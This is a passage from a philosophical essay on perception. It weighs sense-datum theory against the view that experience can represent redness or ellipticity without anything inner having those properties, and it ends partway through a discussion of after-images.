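# Must a representation share the properties of what it represents? The mediation argument against sense-data

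## Perception, representation and the question of shared properties

The philosophy of perception asks what people are aware of when they see, hear or touch something, and how that awareness gives them knowledge of the world. One long-running dispute is whether something in the mind must be like the thing perceived. When a tomato looks red to someone, for example, must there be something red in her mind? Philosophers who believe in sense-data say yes. They hold that she is aware of an item, distinct from the tomato, that really is red. Their opponents reply that a state of her mind or brain can represent a red tomato without being red, much as the word "red" can be printed in black ink.

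### From the tomato to the brain

A ripe tomato on a table in good daylight absorbs much of the light that falls on it and reflects the rest, mostly at the longer wavelengths. Some of the reflected light enters a person's eye. As Byrne explains in *Is Snow White?*, the retina contains rods, which work mainly at night, and three types of cone, each most sensitive to a different part of the visible spectrum (roughly 400 to 700 nanometres). A cone gives the same response to any light it absorbs, so the activity of one cone carries very little information about wavelength. The brain recovers that information by comparing the responses of the three types. Orange light at 600 nanometres produces a large response in the long-wavelength cones, a much smaller one in the middle-wavelength cones and almost none in the short-wavelength cones, while blue light at 475 nanometres produces a very different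 pattern. After much more processing, the person sees a red tomato.

The obvious places to look for the redness in this chain are its two ends, the tomato's surface and the experience of seeing it. The light is a poor candidate because, as Gary Hatfield remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021), wavelengths of light are not themselves coloured in any ordinary sense. The cones and the visual cortex don't turn red either. Aristotle compared perception to wax that takes the imprint of a ring without its gold. Some commentators read him as holding that the clear jelly of the eye actually becomes white when a person looks at snow, but that theory has been abandoned.

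Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, argue that colours are properties of surfaces. They identify colours with types of reflectance, that is, ways of reflecting some wavelengths and absorbing others, and concede that this is probably a minority opinion among colour scientists. A rival view, popular among philosophers, identifies a tomato's redness with its disposition to look red to normal people in daylight. Against this, Byrne cites Mark Johnston's imaginary chameleon, which is green until someone is about to look and then turns red. The chameleon is disposed to look red even while it is green, so the dispositional view wrongly implies that it is red then.

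Many scientists place colour in the perceiver rather than in the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on colour lists several, among them the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who denies that objects or lights have colour as we experience it and treats colour as a psychological property. But "colour is in the experience" can mean either that the experience is red or that it represents something as red when nothing anywhere has that colour. The second view implies that colour illusions are the rule, which is odd but coherent, and it allows someone to deny that tomatoes are red without believing that anything inside the perceiver is red. Byrne and Hilbert suspect that confusion between the two readings is one of the main reasons why textbooks put colour in the mind. That is a guess about how textbook writers reason, and the distinction doesn't depend on it.

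Crane (2005), in *What is the problem of perception?*, warns that people can confuse the philosopher's question about the nature of perception with empirical questions, such as how the sense organs work. Vision scientists can describe the events between the tomato and the experience in any amount of detail, but that would not settle whether the perceiver is aware of any of those events or of anything they produce.

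### Vehicle, content and error

A representation has two sides. Its vehicle is the state or object that does the representing: ink on a page, a pattern of neural firing. Its content is what the vehicle represents as being so. The word "red" in black ink has a vehicle that is black, a few millimetres high and made of three letters, and none of this is true of the colour. On a weather map, a blue patch over Scotland represents cold, but the paper under the patch is no colder than the rest of the sheet. (The map does preserve something of its subject, since places that are further north lie further up the page. That is a likeness of arrangement, and it does nothing to make the paper cold.)

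A representation can share a property with what it represents even when its meaning doesn't depend on sharing it. A glass thermometer left in a pan of hot water soon reaches nearly the same temperature as the water, and this is part of how it works. But it represents 60 degrees by the height of its column against a scale, and a height is not hot. An infrared thermometer gives the same reading from the other side of the kitchen and stays cool.

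The word "content" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* contrasts the contents of a bucket, which are whatever is physically inside it, with the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. If the mind has contents in the bucket sense, seeing red might well require something red in the mind. Most recent philosophers of perception use the newspaper sense. On the most influential version of this view, the content of an experience is the set of conditions under which the experience would be accurate.

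Byrne and Hilbert apply this to the tomato by distinguishing the experience from its object and its content. The experience is an event, presumably in the nervous system, with a beginning and an end. Its object is the tomato, which is not an event. Its content includes the proposition that there is a red bulgy object on the table. The experience represents the colour red, and if it is accurate, the tomato is red, but the experience itself need not be. In their view, people who look for redness in the experience confuse the properties of an experience with the properties it represents. They call this a classic confusion and cite the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who discussed it in 1990.

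Newspaper stories, instrument readings and maps can be false. A stuck thermometer, for example, may read 20 degrees in boiling water. Experience seems to go wrong in the same way. Someone who does not realise she is looking into a mirror may seem to see a red fish in front of her when the fish is behind her. Not everything that misleads is false, though. A car in the driveway may lead a passer-by to think the neighbours are at home when they are out, but a car is not the kind of thing that can be accurate or inaccurate.

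Many theorists hold that whatever cannot misrepresent does not represent. Suppose instead that a state represented whatever caused it. A state caused by a tomato would represent a tomato, and a state caused by a wax fruit would represent a wax fruit. No state could ever be wrong, and "represents a tomato" would mean only "was caused by a tomato". If representing is more than being an effect, there must be cases where a state has the content *red tomato* although no red tomato is there.

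Some philosophers deny that experiences have content of this kind. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that the sensory part of perception is a raw feel which does not purport to represent anything, and that error enters only with judgement. Charles Travis reaches a similar result from a different starting point. He holds that when someone sees Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner, the experience simply presents her with that scene. If she wrongly takes them to be having an affair, the mistake lies in how she takes the scene. Neither philosopher would have much use for the point that the vehicle of an experience need not be red, because on their views experiences do not represent anything. The claim that experience represents is therefore a substantial assumption, although a widely shared one.

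### Sense-data and the two realisms

G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell made the term "sense-data" prominent in the early twentieth century. In 1932, H. H. Price observed that a person looking at a tomato can doubt whether it is a tomato, or whether any physical object is there at all. But in his view she cannot doubt that there is a red, bulgy patch of which she is aware, and that patch is a sense-datum. Hatfield's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists eight points on which the early theorists mostly agreed. The most important one here is that sense-data have the properties they appear to have. If the tomato is really green but the light makes it look red, then the sense-datum is red. Theorists have argued for sense-data from illusion, from hallucination and from the way appearances change with one's viewpoint.

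Unlike an instrument reading or a newspaper story, a sense-datum cannot by itself be mistaken, because it is just as it appears. Sense-datum theorists have disagreed about whether sense-data represent anything. Howard Robinson, who has made the most extensive recent case for sense-data, holds that they do not intrinsically refer to anything beyond themselves, while Frank Jackson held in 1977 that they represent physical objects. Theorists have also disagreed about whether sense-data are in the mind. Moore and Russell at first took them to be non-mental, and the view that they are mental became usual only later.

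Theories of perception commonly divide over whether people perceive the world directly. Direct and indirect realists agree that a tomato exists whether or not anyone is looking at it. Direct realists hold that a person sees the tomato itself, while indirect realists hold that she sees it by way of something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* compares the indirect realist view to seeing oneself in a mirror or watching a football match on television. For most indirect realists, the intermediary is a sense-datum.

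Michael Huemer's *Sense-Data*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two definitions of indirect perception. By Jackson's definition, someone perceives a thing indirectly if she perceives it by virtue of perceiving something else, as she sees a table by virtue of seeing the part of its surface that faces her. By the causal definition, she perceives a thing indirectly if her awareness of something else causes her awareness of it, as when she learns the temperature of a pot of water from a thermometer. Even an ordinary look at a tomato is indirect by Jackson's definition, since only the front of it is in view. But the front of a tomato is not in anyone's mind, so showing that perception is indirect does not by itself show that we perceive inner red patches.

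Direct realists disagree about which properties an object keeps when nobody perceives it. Naive direct realists think that an unseen tomato keeps all the properties that people normally perceive it to have, including colour. Scientific direct realists think that it keeps only some, such as shape and mass, and that colour depends on perceivers. Philosophers often add that direct realism is what everybody believes before doing any philosophy. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2025), in *Scientific or Naïve?*, point out that this is an empirical assumption about people's beliefs, and that it assumes there is a single common-sense view of vision.

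The best-known objection to indirect realism is that it puts a veil between people and the world. If people directly perceive only their own sense-data, then their beliefs about objects such as tomatoes must be based on those sense-data, and every one of those beliefs might be false. Hume came close to accepting this conclusion. He held that nothing is ever present to the mind but its own perceptions, and that we cannot know a world behind them.

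How much this counts against sense-data is less clear than it looks. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, direct realists accept that perception can err, so a sceptic can question their perceptual beliefs one by one too. They can reply that when perception succeeds, it makes a person directly aware of the tomato rather than a stand-in. The two theories do differ on this, but the difference gives nobody a way to tell from their own experience that perception has succeeded. Also, not all sense-data theorists think we infer the world from sense-data. C. D. Broad held that people pass from sense-data to beliefs about objects automatically, without inference and perhaps without noticing the sense-data.

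### Three questions that people run together

Much of the trouble comes from treating three questions as one: whether anything comes between the tomato and the perceiver's knowledge of it, whether that intermediary has the redness and roundness that appear, and whether the intermediary is what the perceiver is aware of.

Nobody disputes that light, cone responses and nerve signals come between the tomato and the experience. These are causal intermediaries, links in the chain that makes perception possible. An epistemic intermediary would be something that the perceiver must know first and from which she then comes to know about the tomato, like the thermometer reading in the case of the water. The existence of causal intermediaries is no evidence for epistemic ones, so it does not follow, as some people conclude, that we never really see the tomato, only a retinal image or the brain's response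 to it. A person can attend to her reflection in a mirror, but she cannot attend in the same way to her retinal image while she looks at a tomato, and most people who see perfectly well know nothing about retinas.

Whether an intermediary has the properties that appear is a separate question from whether anyone is aware of it. Descartes thought that the mind immediately experiences its own sensory ideas and arrives at external objects by judgement. Yet according to what Hatfield describes as the current consensus, he did not think that those ideas are coloured. On this reading, redness is in the mind only "representatively", and the mind does not become square when it experiences a square. Lee's *A Theory of Sense-Data* (2024), which sets out to revive the sense-datum theory, separates the questions in the opposite way. It treats sense-data as the vehicles by which people perceive, not as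 the objects that they perceive. If these positions are coherent, showing that an inner item exists leaves open whether it is red, and even a red inner item need not be what a person sees.

The mediation argument grants that perception depends on a vehicle, but denies that the vehicle must have the properties of the thing perceived, and denies that the vehicle is what the perceiver knows by perceiving. "Mediation argument" is a label of convenience. The literature usually uses other names, which refer to somewhat different parts of the argument.

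In 1957, Roderick Chisholm used the term "sense-datum fallacy" for the inference from "something appears elliptical" to "there is an appearance that is elliptical". A year earlier, the psychologist and philosopher U. T. Place had described a "phenomenological fallacy", which he used to criticise a picture of the mind. According to Closer To Truth's *Place's Empirical Identity and the Phenomenological Fallacy*, the mistake is to suppose that people who describe how things look are describing the literal properties of objects on an internal cinema screen. Someone who reports a green after-image (the patch of colour that lingers after staring at something bright) is reporting the sort of experience she would normally have when looking at a green surface, and is not reporting a green object in her brain or anywhere else. The distinction between vehicle and content is more general than either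 charge, since it applies to maps and thermometers as well as minds.

The word "fallacy" may be too strong. Hatfield records A. D. Smith's 2002 reply that sense-datum theorists do not simply infer "is elliptical" from "appears elliptical". They start from an analysis on which perceiving is an act directed at an object, which the perceiver apprehends directly and as it is. They then argue, from illusions and changes of viewpoint, that this object often cannot be the physical thing. They may be wrong, but they have not overlooked the difference between appearing and being. They argue that the two coincide in the special case of what is directly present to the mind.

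## The sense-datum view: something we are aware of really has the colour and shape we see

In December 1909, G. E. Moore introduced the term "sense-data" in a paper to the Aristotelian Society in London. According to Hatfield in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore listed examples: the colours he saw when he looked about him, the sounds he heard, the pain of a toothache, and the fainter images of dreams. He thought it obvious that all of these exist and did not argue for it. The only question he left open was whether they are mental.

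Moore concluded that the colours we see are not mental. When someone sees blue and then green, she performs the same kind of mental act twice, and only the object of the act changes. Her consciousness of blue is mental, but Moore thought that philosophers who call the blue itself mental have failed to distinguish it from the consciousness of it. Bertrand Russell held the same view in 1912.

### The classical notion

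Moore, Russell, Broad and Price disagreed about a good deal, but they mostly accepted the eight points on Hatfield's list. A perceiver is directly aware of a sense-datum, and this awareness is "acquaintance", a simple relation between a mind and what is present to it. The sense-datum has the properties it appears to have, and those properties are determinate, so a visual sense-datum has one exact shade and one exact shape. The perceiver can be aware of it without thinking of any object beyond it, and she knows its properties with certainty. Nobody else can be aware of it. The sense-datum is also distinct from her act of being aware of it.

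On this view, very little is given to the senses. Suppose a cut daisy lies on a table with a mug in front of the middle of its stem. The perceiver's sense-data include a green shape on either side of the mug, but nothing in them shows that the two shapes belong to one stem, so she has to go beyond her sense-data to see a daisy.

Wilfrid Sellars objected in 1956 that sense-datum theorists wanted to hold three claims that cannot all be true: that sensing a red item already involves knowing that it is red, that nobody has to learn how to sense, and that everybody has to learn how to know facts. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds all three, but Russell rejected the first. He thought that a person can be acquainted with a white patch without yet knowing any truth about it. To know that the patch is white, she must make a judgement, and she first has to learn what whiteness is by seeing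 many white things.

Like Moore and Russell, Broad thought that sense-data are not mental, and he denied that their existence depends on the mind. Price allowed that there might be no sense-data without minds, but still classed them as neither mental nor physical. By 1914 Russell had gone further and supposed that a table has an appearance from every place in a room, even where nobody is standing. He called these unseen appearances "sensibilia". On these views, nothing *in the mind* has to be red when a tomato looks red.

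Moore considered whether a sense-datum might be part of the surface of a physical object. Broad (1915), in *Phenomenalism*, remarked that people who follow common sense would like to believe something like this. But the surface of a penny is round, and Moore thought that a penny seen from the side looks elliptical. If the sense-datum is the surface, it only seems elliptical, and sense-data do not always have the properties they appear to have. Moore wavered on this for decades. In his last paper on the subject, in 1957, he gave up the surface view and settled for sense-data that represent physical objects.

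### The table that seems to shrink

The oldest of the standard arguments for sense-data, the argument from perceptual variation, starts from the way a table looks. In Hatfield's reconstruction, Hume's version of 1748 goes roughly as follows:

1. The table that someone sees gets smaller as she walks away from it.
2. The real table stays the same size.
3. So the table that she sees is not the real table.

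Russell argued in the same way from shape. A rectangular tabletop looks like different four-sided shapes to someone walking round it, although the real top stays rectangular. He argued similarly from colour, since part of a brown table looks white where it reflects the window, and from how hard the table feels.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The doubtful premise is that the table she sees gets smaller. It *seems* to get smaller, but Thomas Reid pointed out in 1785 that a thing's appearance can vary while the thing itself does not. To get from how things seem to how they are, Hume and Russell need a further premise, which Howard Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle. According to this principle, if something appears to a person to have a sensible quality, she is aware of something that does have that quality. Broad had already made this the general statement of his theory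 in *Scientific Thought* (1923), where he wrote that whenever a thing appears to him to have some quality, he is directly aware of an object that "really does have the quality".

Huemer's older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument that does not use the Phenomenal Principle. Its premise is that an experience counts as awareness of a thing only if the experience changes when the thing changes and stays the same when the thing stays the same. When a person walks away from a table, her experience changes but the table does not, so by this premise she is not aware of the table. But the premise looks too strong. If someone carries a camera backwards from a table, the table's image shrinks from frame to frame, yet every frame is still a picture of the table. How a thing looks can depend on the viewer's position as well as on the thing itself.

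Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that she sees something other than the table. Hume took this to be an image in the mind, and Russell took it to be neither mental nor physical.

### Broad's penny

The best reason for accepting the Phenomenal Principle comes from Broad, who considered a penny seen from the side. He first ruled out the idea that an appearance is a mistaken judgement. Someone who knows that the penny is round can still be certain that it looks elliptical, whereas she would give up a false belief that it *is* elliptical once she learned the truth. The laws of perspective predict which shape a tilted penny will appear to have, but they do not explain what Broad wanted to know, which is how a penny that stays round can have all these elliptical appearances.

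He saw two possible answers. According to what he called the Multiple Relation Theory, "appearing" is a special relation between a penny, a mind and the characteristic of being elliptical, and nothing elliptical need exist. According to the Object Theory, she is aware of something that really is elliptical. His word for such sense-data was "sensa". He developed this second theory because he could not easily see how the penny would come to look elliptical, and not square or triangular, to someone who was aware of nothing elliptical.

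Broad made the same point with a straight stick half in water. People can easily believe that something has a property it lacks when they know it only indirectly, as they know Julius Caesar or the North Pole. But the stick is in front of them, and they seem to see its bentness. Broad asked how they could if nothing present to their minds is bent. He also argued that even if scientists are right that physical objects are not really red or hot, a scientist who looks at a penny stamp has the same experience as everyone else, and naturally describes it as awareness of a squarish red patch. If neither the patch nor the stamp is red, it is unclear where anyone got the idea of red.

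Optics answers part of Broad's challenge. Light from a tilted disc casts an elliptical image on the retina, and light from a tilted square would cast a different one. This explains what *causes* the penny to look elliptical and not square, and a sense-datum theorist needs the same optics to explain why the sense-datum is elliptical. It is harder to say what it is for an elliptical shape to figure in a viewer's experience at all. She is not aware of her elliptical retinal image, and the penny she is aware of is round. The sense-datum theorist can say that she is aware of a sense-datum, which is elliptical. Anyone who rejects sense-data has to explain how the shape comes into her experience when nothing she is aware of has it, and it is not enough to say that the penny "just looks" that way.

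Broad said he no longer regarded the argument as absolutely conclusive, because he was inclined to think the Multiple Relation Theory could explain the facts too. He warned his readers that the theory might well be true, but noted that nobody had yet worked it out in any detail.

Broad introduced sensa to explain how a round penny can appear elliptical. If a round sensum could appear elliptical too, he would need appearances of appearances, and so on without end. He therefore held that a sensum is at least all that it appears to be. It may have details that nobody notices, and someone may wrongly judge that it is *exactly* round, since that is a judgement that its curvature never varies. But he said it would be fatal to the theory if a sensum seemed to have more detail than it has.

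Not everyone agrees that the penny looks elliptical. Many people who look at one from the side say that it looks round and tilted. The early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists held that people see the elliptical shape only under special laboratory conditions or after the kind of training that artists get. J. J. Gibson, a later psychologist, said that a neighbour's plate at a dinner party looks like a circle at a slant and therefore looks circular. Broad knew that people often need persuading that the penny looks elliptical. He compared sensa to print. Readers attend to what the words mean and rarely to the shapes of the letters, but they could not grasp the meaning without the print, and a proofreader can attend to the letters when she chooses.

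The print analogy explains how people could overlook an elliptical sensum, but it doesn't show that one exists. If a tilted penny looks round, it gives no support to sense-data. Broad's question can still be asked about other cases, though. Price observed that objects keep their apparent shape only within a few feet of the observer, and that this constancy begins to fail beyond that distance. A half-submerged stick, for example, also looks bent even to people who know that it is straight.

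### From illusion to hallucination

Price's argument from illusion begins with cases in which things look other than they are and extends the result to cases in which they look exactly as they are. Hatfield illustrates it with a football. Slightly shortened, the steps are:

1. Someone who looks at a football far away is acquainted with something flat and circular.
2. The surface of the ball is spherical, so she is acquainted with something other than that surface. Call it a sense-datum.
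3. She walks up to the ball and is now acquainted with something that bulges, as the ball really does.
4. Her experience changes gradually along the way, without any noticeable break.
5. It is not plausible that experiences so alike have objects of radically different kinds.
6. So she is acquainted with a sense-datum the whole way, even when she is close to the ball and sees it as it is.

The first step, from "the ball looks flat" to "she is acquainted with something flat", relies on the Phenomenal Principle. The claim that such similar experiences must have the same kind of object, often called the continuity premise, is a separate assumption.

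J. L. Austin attacked both in lectures at Oxford from 1947, published in 1962 as *Sense and Sensibilia*. His complaint that nobody would ordinarily call a penny seen from the side an illusion has little force, because Russell, Moore and Broad did not call it one either. His attack on the Phenomenal Principle is more important. In an example that Huemer quotes, Austin imagines a church camouflaged to look like a barn. People looking at it see a church that looks like a barn, and nobody is tempted to add that they also see an immaterial barn. Likewise, people looking at the stick in water see a straight stick that looks bent.

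The example shows that "it looks like a barn" does not entail "someone sees a barn", but it may not answer Broad. A church camouflaged as a barn looks like one because it really has some of a barn's colours and outlines, whereas the stick looks bent without having a bent shape. A sense-datum theorist can therefore agree with Austin about the church and still ask where the bent shape comes from.

Austin also rejected the continuity premise. He argued that even if philosophers introduce a special object to explain a case where perception goes wrong, they need not introduce one for every case that seems the same to the perceiver. A wax tomato can look exactly like a real one and still be a different kind of thing. Price had the beginnings of a reply, since he relied on an unbroken series of experiences and not just on two that are alike. If the perceiver sees a sense-datum at the start of the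 series and the ball at the end, then what she sees must change at some step without her noticing. This seems odd, but only to someone who already accepts that she is acquainted with a sense-datum when the ball is far away. If she sees the ball all along, and it looks flat from a distance, then there is no such change. The continuity premise can extend sense-data from cases where perception goes wrong to cases where it does not, but only the Phenomenal Principle can establish that the first cases involve them.

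Hallucination is harder for the critics to explain. Price extended his argument to it, and Huemer gives an example. Sally sees a table in the normal way, while Sam has a perfectly realistic hallucination of one because scientists are stimulating his brain. The brain states that determine how things look are the same in both. Austin could say that people who look at the church see a church, but Sam has no table in front of him to see, so it seems that he must be aware of a mental image. If his brain state produced that image, the same brain state should produce one in Sally, whatever caused that state. So Sally is aware of a mental image too.

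Lee's *A Theory of Sense-Data* reduces the argument to three premises: anyone who has a perceptual experience is presented with some particular thing that exists; for every perception, there could be a hallucination that feels just the same; and experiences that feel the same are of the same basic kind. Since the hallucinating person is not presented with an external object, she must be presented with something else, and so must the perceiver.

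The first of these premises takes the place of the Phenomenal Principle here, though it is a little weaker because it does not say that the thing presented has the colour that appears. Intentionalists usually reject it. They hold that Sam's experience represents a table, and that an experience can represent a table when no table is there. This also weakens Huemer's version, because the shared brain state might produce the same representation in Sally and Sam without producing an image for either of them to be aware of. Others, known as disjunctivists, deny that perception and hallucination are the same kind of state, however alike they seem. To answer Broad, all of these philosophers still have to explain why Sam seems to see a brown table and not, say, a pink rat.

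### Jackson's argument from colour

Frank Jackson thought that the arguments from variation and illusion fail. In *Perception* (1977) he started instead from the point that a person sees a tomato in virtue of seeing the part of its surface that faces her. He added that she sees this part in virtue of seeing a patch with a certain colour and shape, and that she does not see the patch in virtue of seeing anything else. Jackson concluded that she immediately sees a coloured patch, which he called a sense-datum.

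This does not rule out that the patch is the skin of the tomato. To prove that it is mental, Jackson argued that colour is not a physical property. Physics describes particles and forces, which have no colour. He held that only properties recognised by science exist in the external world and act on the eyes and the brain. If the patch is coloured and nothing physical is, the patch must be a mental item that the brain produces.

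Philosophers who identify colours with ways of reflecting light will reject the claim about physics. Huemer describes a difficulty for their view, which is that two objects that reflect light in very different ways can both look orange. Byrne and Hilbert can reply that both objects have the same type of reflectance. Hatfield objects instead that optics studies colour perception, so it is too quick to conclude from particles having no colour that colour experience falls outside the physical world.

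A more direct reply accepts everything Jackson says about physics. Someone who thinks experience represents colours that nothing has will agree with him that tomatoes are not red, but will deny that anyone sees a patch that really is red. To refute this view, Jackson must assume that a patch that looks coloured is coloured. So although he does not argue from the tilted penny or the bent stick, his argument about colour still depends on the Phenomenal Principle.

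### Robinson and Warren

Few philosophers now accept the sense-datum theory, though it was close to orthodox in the early twentieth century. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, fewer than 1% of respondents accepted it. Another 4% leaned towards it according to Warren, in *The Sense-Data Language and External World Skepticism*, or 5% according to Lee. Lee attributes its present unpopularity more to sociology than to good arguments.

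Howard Robinson defended the theory in *Perception* (1994) and again in *Perception and Idealism* (2022). Much of his case rests on illusion and hallucination, but he adds an argument from the time light takes to travel. Someone may look up at a star that ceased to exist a thousand years ago. If people can only perceive what exists at the time, she does not perceive the star. And since light takes time to arrive from anywhere, she never perceives the objects around her either. Hatfield makes the assumption about timing explicit. A critic can reject it and say that she sees the star as it was, since nothing in the physics shows that seeing must be simultaneous with what is seen.

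Robinson's causal argument is harder to dismiss. Brain processes can make someone seem to perceive an object when no such object is there. Robinson holds that she must then be aware of some other object that has the qualities that appear, and that the same must be true of ordinary perception, since it can be indistinguishable from such a case. The first step relies on the Phenomenal Principle and the second on the continuity premise. In his 2022 book he strengthens his case against direct realism and devotes several chapters to the theory that experience merely represents qualities, which he opposes largely because of what experience is like. He thinks that the arguments for sense-data, if they succeed, support a form of idealism over physical realism. Many readers who find his premises plausible will be reluctant to accept idealism.

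Warren tries to derive sense-data from much weaker assumptions. "I see a red apple" is false if the speaker is hallucinating, but "it seems to me that I see a red apple" may still be true. Warren proposes adding a rule to English that lets anyone who accepts the second sentence say "I am directly visually aware of a seeming-red-apple". It then follows that there is something the speaker is directly visually aware of, which Warren calls a sense-datum. The step resembles the one from "there are four moons" to "the number of moons is four", which introduces a number without seeming to add anything to the facts.

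To explain how a rule of language could settle what exists, Warren appeals to quantifier variance, the doctrine that "there is" can have slightly different meanings in different languages. In a world with only two particles, English speakers would count two objects, while speakers of a language that treats any two objects as making up a third would count three. On Warren's view, they do not disagree about any fact, and both are right in their own language. Speakers of the extended English are likewise right to say that there are sense-data, and they have not created anything by saying so.

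Even if all this is correct, it does not follow that the seeming-red-apple is red, and Warren does not claim that it does. Warren treats whether to allow the step from "seeming-red" to "red" as a practical question about how best to build the language. Warren prefers to call the sense-datum *red\** and tries to stay neutral about whether red\* and red are the same property. So a person can accept Warren's sense-data and reject the Phenomenal Principle.

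Sense-data obtained in this way are also unlikely to explain much. Warren wants a person's awareness of a seeming-red-apple to help explain why she seems to see a red apple. But this seems no more explanatory than saying that there are four moons because the number of moons is four. Warren's better argument is that a language with words for sense-data would be useful. Some experiences are so disordered that they do not resemble the sight of any possible scene, and we may be unable to describe them by saying what they are "as if". A sense-datum language could describe them. Warren adds that people already speak a little of this language when they talk about a red after-image.

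### Where sense-data are, and how many speckles they have

If a visual sense-datum literally has a shape, it seems it should be somewhere. Huemer finds a problem with each possible location. When someone sees a table, nothing table-shaped appears in her brain. If her sense-datum is where the table is, then the sense-datum in a hallucination has no place to be. Jackson held that sense-data are where they appear to be, but a person can dream of a place that does not exist. Placing a sense-datum where the object appears also risks conflict with special relativity, because her brain state would sometimes have to cause a distant effect faster than light could travel there. Other theorists, including Russell and Price, have given sense-data a private space of their own, and must then explain how events in physical space affect what happens in it.

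Warren replies that most sense-data have no location at all, though a stomach ache can be in the stomach. Triangles in geometry have shapes, and nobody asks where they are. This reply is easier for Warren to make than for the classical theorists, because Warren's sense-data need only be shaped\*, not shaped. Broad said that the thing he was aware of was elliptical in the same plain sense as a bent piece of wire, and it is hard to see how anything could be elliptical in that sense and be nowhere. The classical theorist can accept a private space, but that is a lot to assume in order to explain how a penny looks.

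The problem of the speckled hen, which A. J. Ayer credited to Gilbert Ryle, concerns the claim that sense-data are determinate. Someone glances at a hen with many speckles and cannot say how many she saw. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on sense-data, if her sense-datum has exactly the properties it appears to have, it seems that it must have speckles but no definite number of them, and it is hard to see how an actual speckled thing could be like that.

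Ayer accepted that there is no fact about the number of speckles, and Warren thinks this is right in some cases. This answer gives up the classical claim that sense-data are always determinate. But the sense-datum can fail to appear to have forty speckles, or forty-one, or any other particular number, and it does not follow that it appears to have no particular number. A theorist who holds only that sense-data have all the properties they appear to have can say that there were forty-one speckles and that she did not count them. She loses some of her certainty about her own sense-data, though she can still be certain that what she saw was speckled. Broad had already allowed that sensa may have more detail than anyone notices. His theory would face a problem only if a sensum appeared to have a speckle that it lacked, and the hen example gives no reason to think that this ever happens.

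## The mediation argument and its examples

Most arguments for sense-data rely on the Phenomenal Principle, by which anyone to whom something looks red is aware of something red. The mediation argument attacks this principle. It also attacks the idea that whatever comes between a person and a tomato must be what she really knows. The two targets need different treatment, so the argument has two halves. In the first half, F can be any sensible quality, such as being red or elliptical:

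1. A vehicle can carry the knowledge that something is F without itself being F.
2. When something appears F to a person, she may simply be in a state that represents something as F.
3. So the fact that something appears F to her does not show that anything she is aware of, or anything inside her, is F.

The other half concerns what she knows:

4. A vehicle can give someone knowledge of a thing even if she knows nothing about the vehicle.
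5. So the fact that she knows about a tomato by means of a vehicle does not show that she knows only the vehicle, or that she has to know the vehicle first.

Steps 1 and 4 are only claims that something can happen, so one good example would establish each. Step 2 is harder to establish, because a sense-datum theorist can agree that the word "red" need not be red but reply that seeing red is nothing like reading a word. Still, she wants to infer a red item from a red appearance, so she has to rule step 2 out, while her critic only has to show that she hasn't.

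### Vehicles unlike the things they represent

Ben-Yami's *The Development of Descartes’ Idea of Representation by Correspondence* quotes a passage on engraving from the fourth discourse of Descartes' *Optics* (1637). Descartes observed that, by the rules of perspective, an oval often represents a circle better than another circle would, and a rhombus often represents a square better than another square. He concluded that an engraving sometimes ought not to resemble its object if it is to represent it well. This claim is stronger than step 1 requires. An artist who wants to show a round penny lying at a slant has to draw an ellipse. The ellipse shares the outline that the penny projects towards a certain viewpoint, but not the penny's shape.

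Ben-Yami thinks Descartes got the idea from his mathematics, in which lengths stand for numbers. In private notes from 1619–20, Descartes described a hinged compass with sliding rulers for solving the equation *x*³ = *x* + 2. The rulers form a chain of similar triangles. If the first ruler meets one arm at distance 1 from the hinge, and the next meets the other arm at distance *x*, the two after that meet the arms at distances *x*² and *x*³. The points at *x* and *x*³ lie on the same arm, and the user opens the compass until these points are 2 units apart. Then *x*³ = *x* + 2, so she measures *x* and gets about 1.52. Numbers have no length, but lengths on the compass can represent them because the lengths stand in the same ratios as the numbers.

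Descartes also mentioned words, saying that signs and words can stimulate the mind although they "in no way resemble the things they signify" (quoted in Ortín Nadal 2024, *Descartes on Natural Signs and the Case of Sensory Perception*). It is not clear that he was making the point in step 1. Ortín Nadal thinks he was mainly asking how motions in the brain can cause sensations that are so unlike them. Ben-Yami likewise takes the example of words in *The World* to be about causes that don't resemble their effects. Ben-Yami also reads Descartes as holding that we are immediately aware of ideas in our own minds. On that reading, Descartes accepted something like the first half of the mediation argument and rejected the second.

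The physiologist and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went further than Descartes had with his example of engravings. In *The Facts in Perception*, an address he gave in Berlin in 1878, Helmholtz held that sensations are signs of things, not images of them. An image has to resemble its object in some way, as a statue resembles its subject in form and a painting resembles it in colour too. A sign need not resemble its object at all, as long as similar objects acting in similar circumstances produce similar signs.

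His evidence came from how nerves respond to stimulation. Light, an electric current and pressure on the eyeball all produce sensations of light if they excite the optic nerve, while the radiation that the eye senses as light feels warm on the skin. So the kind of sensation depends on the nerve and not on what excites it. Different causes can also produce the same sensation within a single sense. Red mixed with greenish blue looks white, and so does yellow mixed with ultramarine. The signs still preserve regularity. If a type of berry develops red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, people will find that the red ones taste sweet, even if neither the redness nor the sweetness they sense is like anything in the berry.

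But Helmholtz was comparing the sensation with the external object, and a sense-datum theorist could accept all of this. Jackson, for example, believed that the coloured item is mental and that physical objects have no colour. He could say that a red sense-datum is a sign of a berry that is not red. Helmholtz's examples support the claim that a sign need not resemble its object, but they don't show that something can appear red to a person when nothing in her mind is red.

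### After-images

Place and Smart addressed this gap. Place (1956), in *Is consciousness a brain process?*, held that we learn to describe physical things first, and that we describe our experiences by mentioning the things that normally cause them. He thought that people who believe in an inner cinema have this order backwards, because they suppose that we first describe how a thing looks and then work out what it is like. Suppose a stationary light appears to someone to move. To explain her report, a physiologist has to show that her brain is undergoing the sort of process that normally occurs when she watches a moving light, but he doesn't have to find anything that moves along with the apparent light.

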